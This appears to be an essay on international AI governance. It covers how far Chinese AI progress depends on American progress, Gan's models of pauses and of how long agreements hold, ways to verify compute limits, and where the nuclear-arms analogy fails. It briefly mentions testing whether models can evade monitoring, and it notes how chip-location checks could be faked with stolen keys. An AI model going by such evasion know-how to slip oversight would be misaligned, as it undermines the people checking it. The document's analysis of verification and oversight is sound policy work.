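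mtslive, in *America First*, takes the idea further. If Chinese progress follows American progress, a slowdown in the United States alone might be almost as effective as a global one, and much faster to arrange. The essay acknowledges that its evidence consists mostly of social media posts and that the argument is speculation. It also notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American companies now use. It calls for someone to measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

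The most precise figure for Chinese dependence comes from a mathematical model by an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. The second source dries up as the gap closes, so a follower needs longer to catch a stationary leader than the gap suggests. If u is the ratio of absorbed progress to own progress at the start, then

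time to catch up ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

A six-month lead and a one-year catch-up time give a u of about 3.9, so about 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. A four-month lead would make it 94%, and an eight-month lead 58%. These percentages are the share of China's progress that would have to come from the leader for the one-year catch-up time to be right. They aren't independent evidence for that time, which is the AI Futures Project's own estimate.

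Gan also simulated what happens if the United States slows down and the follower does not. The simulation starts with a six-month lead and the AI Futures Project's 75% risk for an American program at full speed. The first column of results assumes that a country that safely completes the most advanced AI can also end the danger from the other's program. The second assumes that the other program continues and remains dangerous.

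| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both programs run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| US pauses for 12 months, continuing safety research | 29% | 94% |
| US spends 5% of compute on capability, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| US uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| US caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
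| Both pause for 24 months, continuing safety research | 7% | 79% |

The risk levels depend on the assumed 75%, so the comparisons matter more. In the first column, a one-year American pause does almost as well as a one-year pause by both countries, which would leave a 27% risk. This supports the argument in *America First*, but only for about a year, because the follower then catches up. The second column gives little support to either approach. As in the earlier calculation of joint risk, a safe American program does not remove the danger from a Chinese one. Better safety in the follower's program helps most there. If the follower made safety progress as fast as the leader does at full speed, the 94% risk after an American pause would fall to 62%.

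The simulation also counts against the AI Futures Project's preferred policy. The group wants to slow down late, when models are most dangerous and most useful for safety research. In Gan's simulation, a cap on American risk slows the United States at that stage and makes matters worse, because the follower draws close while both countries have their most dangerous models. The group would reply that the United States could relax the cap if China began to catch up. That is reasonable, but the United States would then speed up at the most dangerous stage.

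As in Jervis's security dilemma, a long American lead may also make rivals hurry. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government may promise this sincerely, but a later government with overwhelming power might break the promise, and by then nobody could impose a penalty large enough to deter it. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible while rivals are unsure whether AI will bring such power.

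### How inspectors could check a limit

To verify a limit on AI, inspectors would have to confirm that declared computers are doing what their owners say and look for undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of specialized chips for months. Smaller users would not need inspection.

Inspectors could begin by visiting data centers, comparing the chips there with a declared list, and installing cameras to show whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies can make the chips and developers can spread one training run across many sites. Future chips might report their own location by replying to signals from servers around the world.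 The time each reply takes would set a maximum distance between the chip and the server. But anyone who extracted the secret key inside a chip could fake its replies.

The next step is to account for what the chips do, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can match 95% of that to declared work, 3.6 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, the equivalent of 5,000 chips running all month. If each of those chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months. Inspectors could therefore rule out an undeclared run of that size at this site only if it took less time than that.

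Inspectors could test the declarations by repeating short samples of a training run and checking whether they got the same results. They would need a data center that both governments trusted not to leak the model. Power meters and devices that tap the network between chips could show whether a site was doing more work than declared. An agreement could also restrict the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128 could still answer customers' questions, which requires sending little data in or out, but it could not efficiently join thousands of others in a large training run.

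| Method | What it could catch | What it could miss | Ready to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | Chips missing from a declared site | Smuggled or undeclared chips | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that someone has moved | Older chips and stolen keys | No |
| Power meters and network taps | Large undeclared jobs at known sites | Disguised work and hidden sites | No |
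| Repeating parts of training | False records of how a company trained a model | Work on undeclared chips | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams | Yes |
| Satellites and spying | New data centers, chip purchases, secret plans | Much of what happens inside | Yes |

The verification methods that are ready now depend on people and access, while most technical ones still need years of work. Scher and Thiergart think one promising device, a secure processor attached to existing chips, could be ready to install in less than two years. Baker and colleagues expect all such devices to be easy to get around until researchers have tested them much more rigorously. Whistleblowers need no new technology, but they would face greater risk in China than in the United States.

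The nearest thing to an inspection today is outside evaluation at American AI companies. Anthropic gave METR unreleased test scores and let it interview researchers, then removed a good deal from the report before publication to avoid showing competitors how to go faster. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also agreed to some form of resident outside evaluators. These companies worried about their secrets even with friendly evaluators they had invited, and they would worry more about a Chinese inspector. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that governments will refuse inspections that reveal too much.

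Export controls could make inspection easier. Scher and Thiergart point out that if fewer countries have large numbers of chips, fewer governments have to accept inspectors. They add that very strong controls and security might make an agreement unnecessary, at least for a while. But inspectors would not know to look for smuggled chips, so smuggling would also weaken a later agreement.

### Civilian and military uses

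Critics object that inspectors cannot tell military AI from civilian AI, since the same chips and often the same model serve both purposes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall a sensor that distinguished banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can identify a harmful model before it does harm.

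An agreement could avoid the problem by limiting large training runs whatever their purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal report took the same approach to uranium mining. Inspectors could also test a model for dangerous abilities without either side seeing the other's secrets, by running the test inside a secure part of a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved. But a limit on all large training runs would also delay useful models, and it would not restrict military use of existing ones.

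### Better algorithms need less compute

The stronger objection is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports his view that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that rules applying only above 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models.

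backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment posted the next day, calls this very bad news for Plan A. That plan would publish AI research, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every computer cluster large enough to exploit it. If smaller clusters are enough, publication could help the very people whom inspectors cannot see. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

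In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. Companies could promise not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

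IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, would combine measures including capability tests, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. McCandlish also wants to lower the legal threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would cover more of Anthropic's own models. Both replies are sensible, but they make inspection harder. The 5,000 unexplained chips in the example above could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months. Capability tests avoid this problem,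 but inspectors can test only the models they know about.

### How long an agreement could last

Gan's paper examines how long two countries would keep a promise to pause. It assumes that they stop making models more capable but continue building data centers, so their compute doubles every six months. A country that cheats late in the pause therefore has far more chips than one that cheats at the start. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to match the leader's models. After one year of honest pausing, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap between the countries' models has not changed.

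The leader must discover the cheating within that time, which Gan calls the response window. Let C be the value to a country of mutual restraint, R the value of an open race, and T the value of getting ahead in secret. If monitoring would expose a cheat at an average rate of m times a month, and the window is w months long, cheating does not pay as long as

m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than C − R, the amount it gains by avoiding a race. Gan's main example sets C at 2.5, R at 1 and T at 3.2, which makes the logarithm about 0.383. Each unit of m costs a country 27, so it will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 units. The window must therefore last at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of pausing, the window is shorter than that and the agreement is no longer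 worth its cost.

| Change to the main example | Agreement holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

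At the start, monitoring needs only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time to make cheating unprofitable. However, the values of C, R and T are invented, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the numbers behind them. The exact month is the least reliable result, and it matters less than the finding that growing stocks of chips make a pause less stable even while both countries obey it.

Two of the assumptions are especially doubtful. Gan treats the follower as successful once it passes the level at which the leader paused, but in the simulation the leader can resume work after the pause and still finish first, so cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself. The example also uses milder risks than the simulation. If a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader might tolerate cheating rather than restart the race, so its threat to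 respond would not be believable at first. With those risks, the agreement would hold only between months 6 and 10.

Compute growth is one of the largest influences on the result, and Gan takes it as given. An agreement could instead restrict new data centers or chip production, which should lengthen the window. The AI Futures Project also worries about compute growth, because idle compute would allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Plan A therefore gives each side the means to destroy the other's chips. Governments would probably accept a limit on construction more easily than that.

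### How an agreement would end

Past treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the exit terms of treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them names conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end, and most explain only how a dissatisfied member may leave.

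Finke considers an agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the compute used to train a model, and proposes an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organization would draw up conditions for raising the cap, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier by giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data center has taken about that long, so the parties would have time to react if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

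Finke acknowledges that a cap on compute would not stop progress, because algorithms and data would continue to improve. A cap that was strict in the first year might allow much more capable models by the fifth. In Gan's example, a full pause would similarly become unstable long before five years had passed. The organization might therefore need the power to tighten the cap as well as raise it, and members would probably resist tightening more.

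### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It can help people state their disagreements precisely and avoid policies that failed. The comparison is most useful for understanding how governments behave. In both cases, two leading countries fear each other's progress, want to keep their secrets, and depend on an input that few suppliers can make. One study in the review found that sharing complicated nuclear safety methods required close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Sharing AI safety methods would probably require the same.

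The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the physical facts that made nuclear inspection possible. A bomb needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, a requirement that has changed little since inspections began, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, which is impossible with a warhead. A large nuclear explosion is hard to hide, but a country can train and test an AI model without producing any signal that a distant sensor would detect. A pledge like the one Fermi and Rabi proposed for the hydrogen bomb would therefore not work for AI.

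AI may also change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating, as Fujimoto and Benz note. Even a short treaty like New START took about a year to negotiate, longer than the average American lead in AI. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest that it may be too early for limits on military AI, and that governments could start with confidence-building measures.

When the United States agreed to arms limits with the Soviet Union in 1972, it already had satellites that could help check compliance. It has no similar head start with AI, because satellites can find a large data center but cannot tell what its chips are computing. However, an American regulator enforcing limits on compute at home would need many of the same meters, auditors and secure test sites as an international inspector. The United States could develop and test these in its own data centers now, without China's consent.
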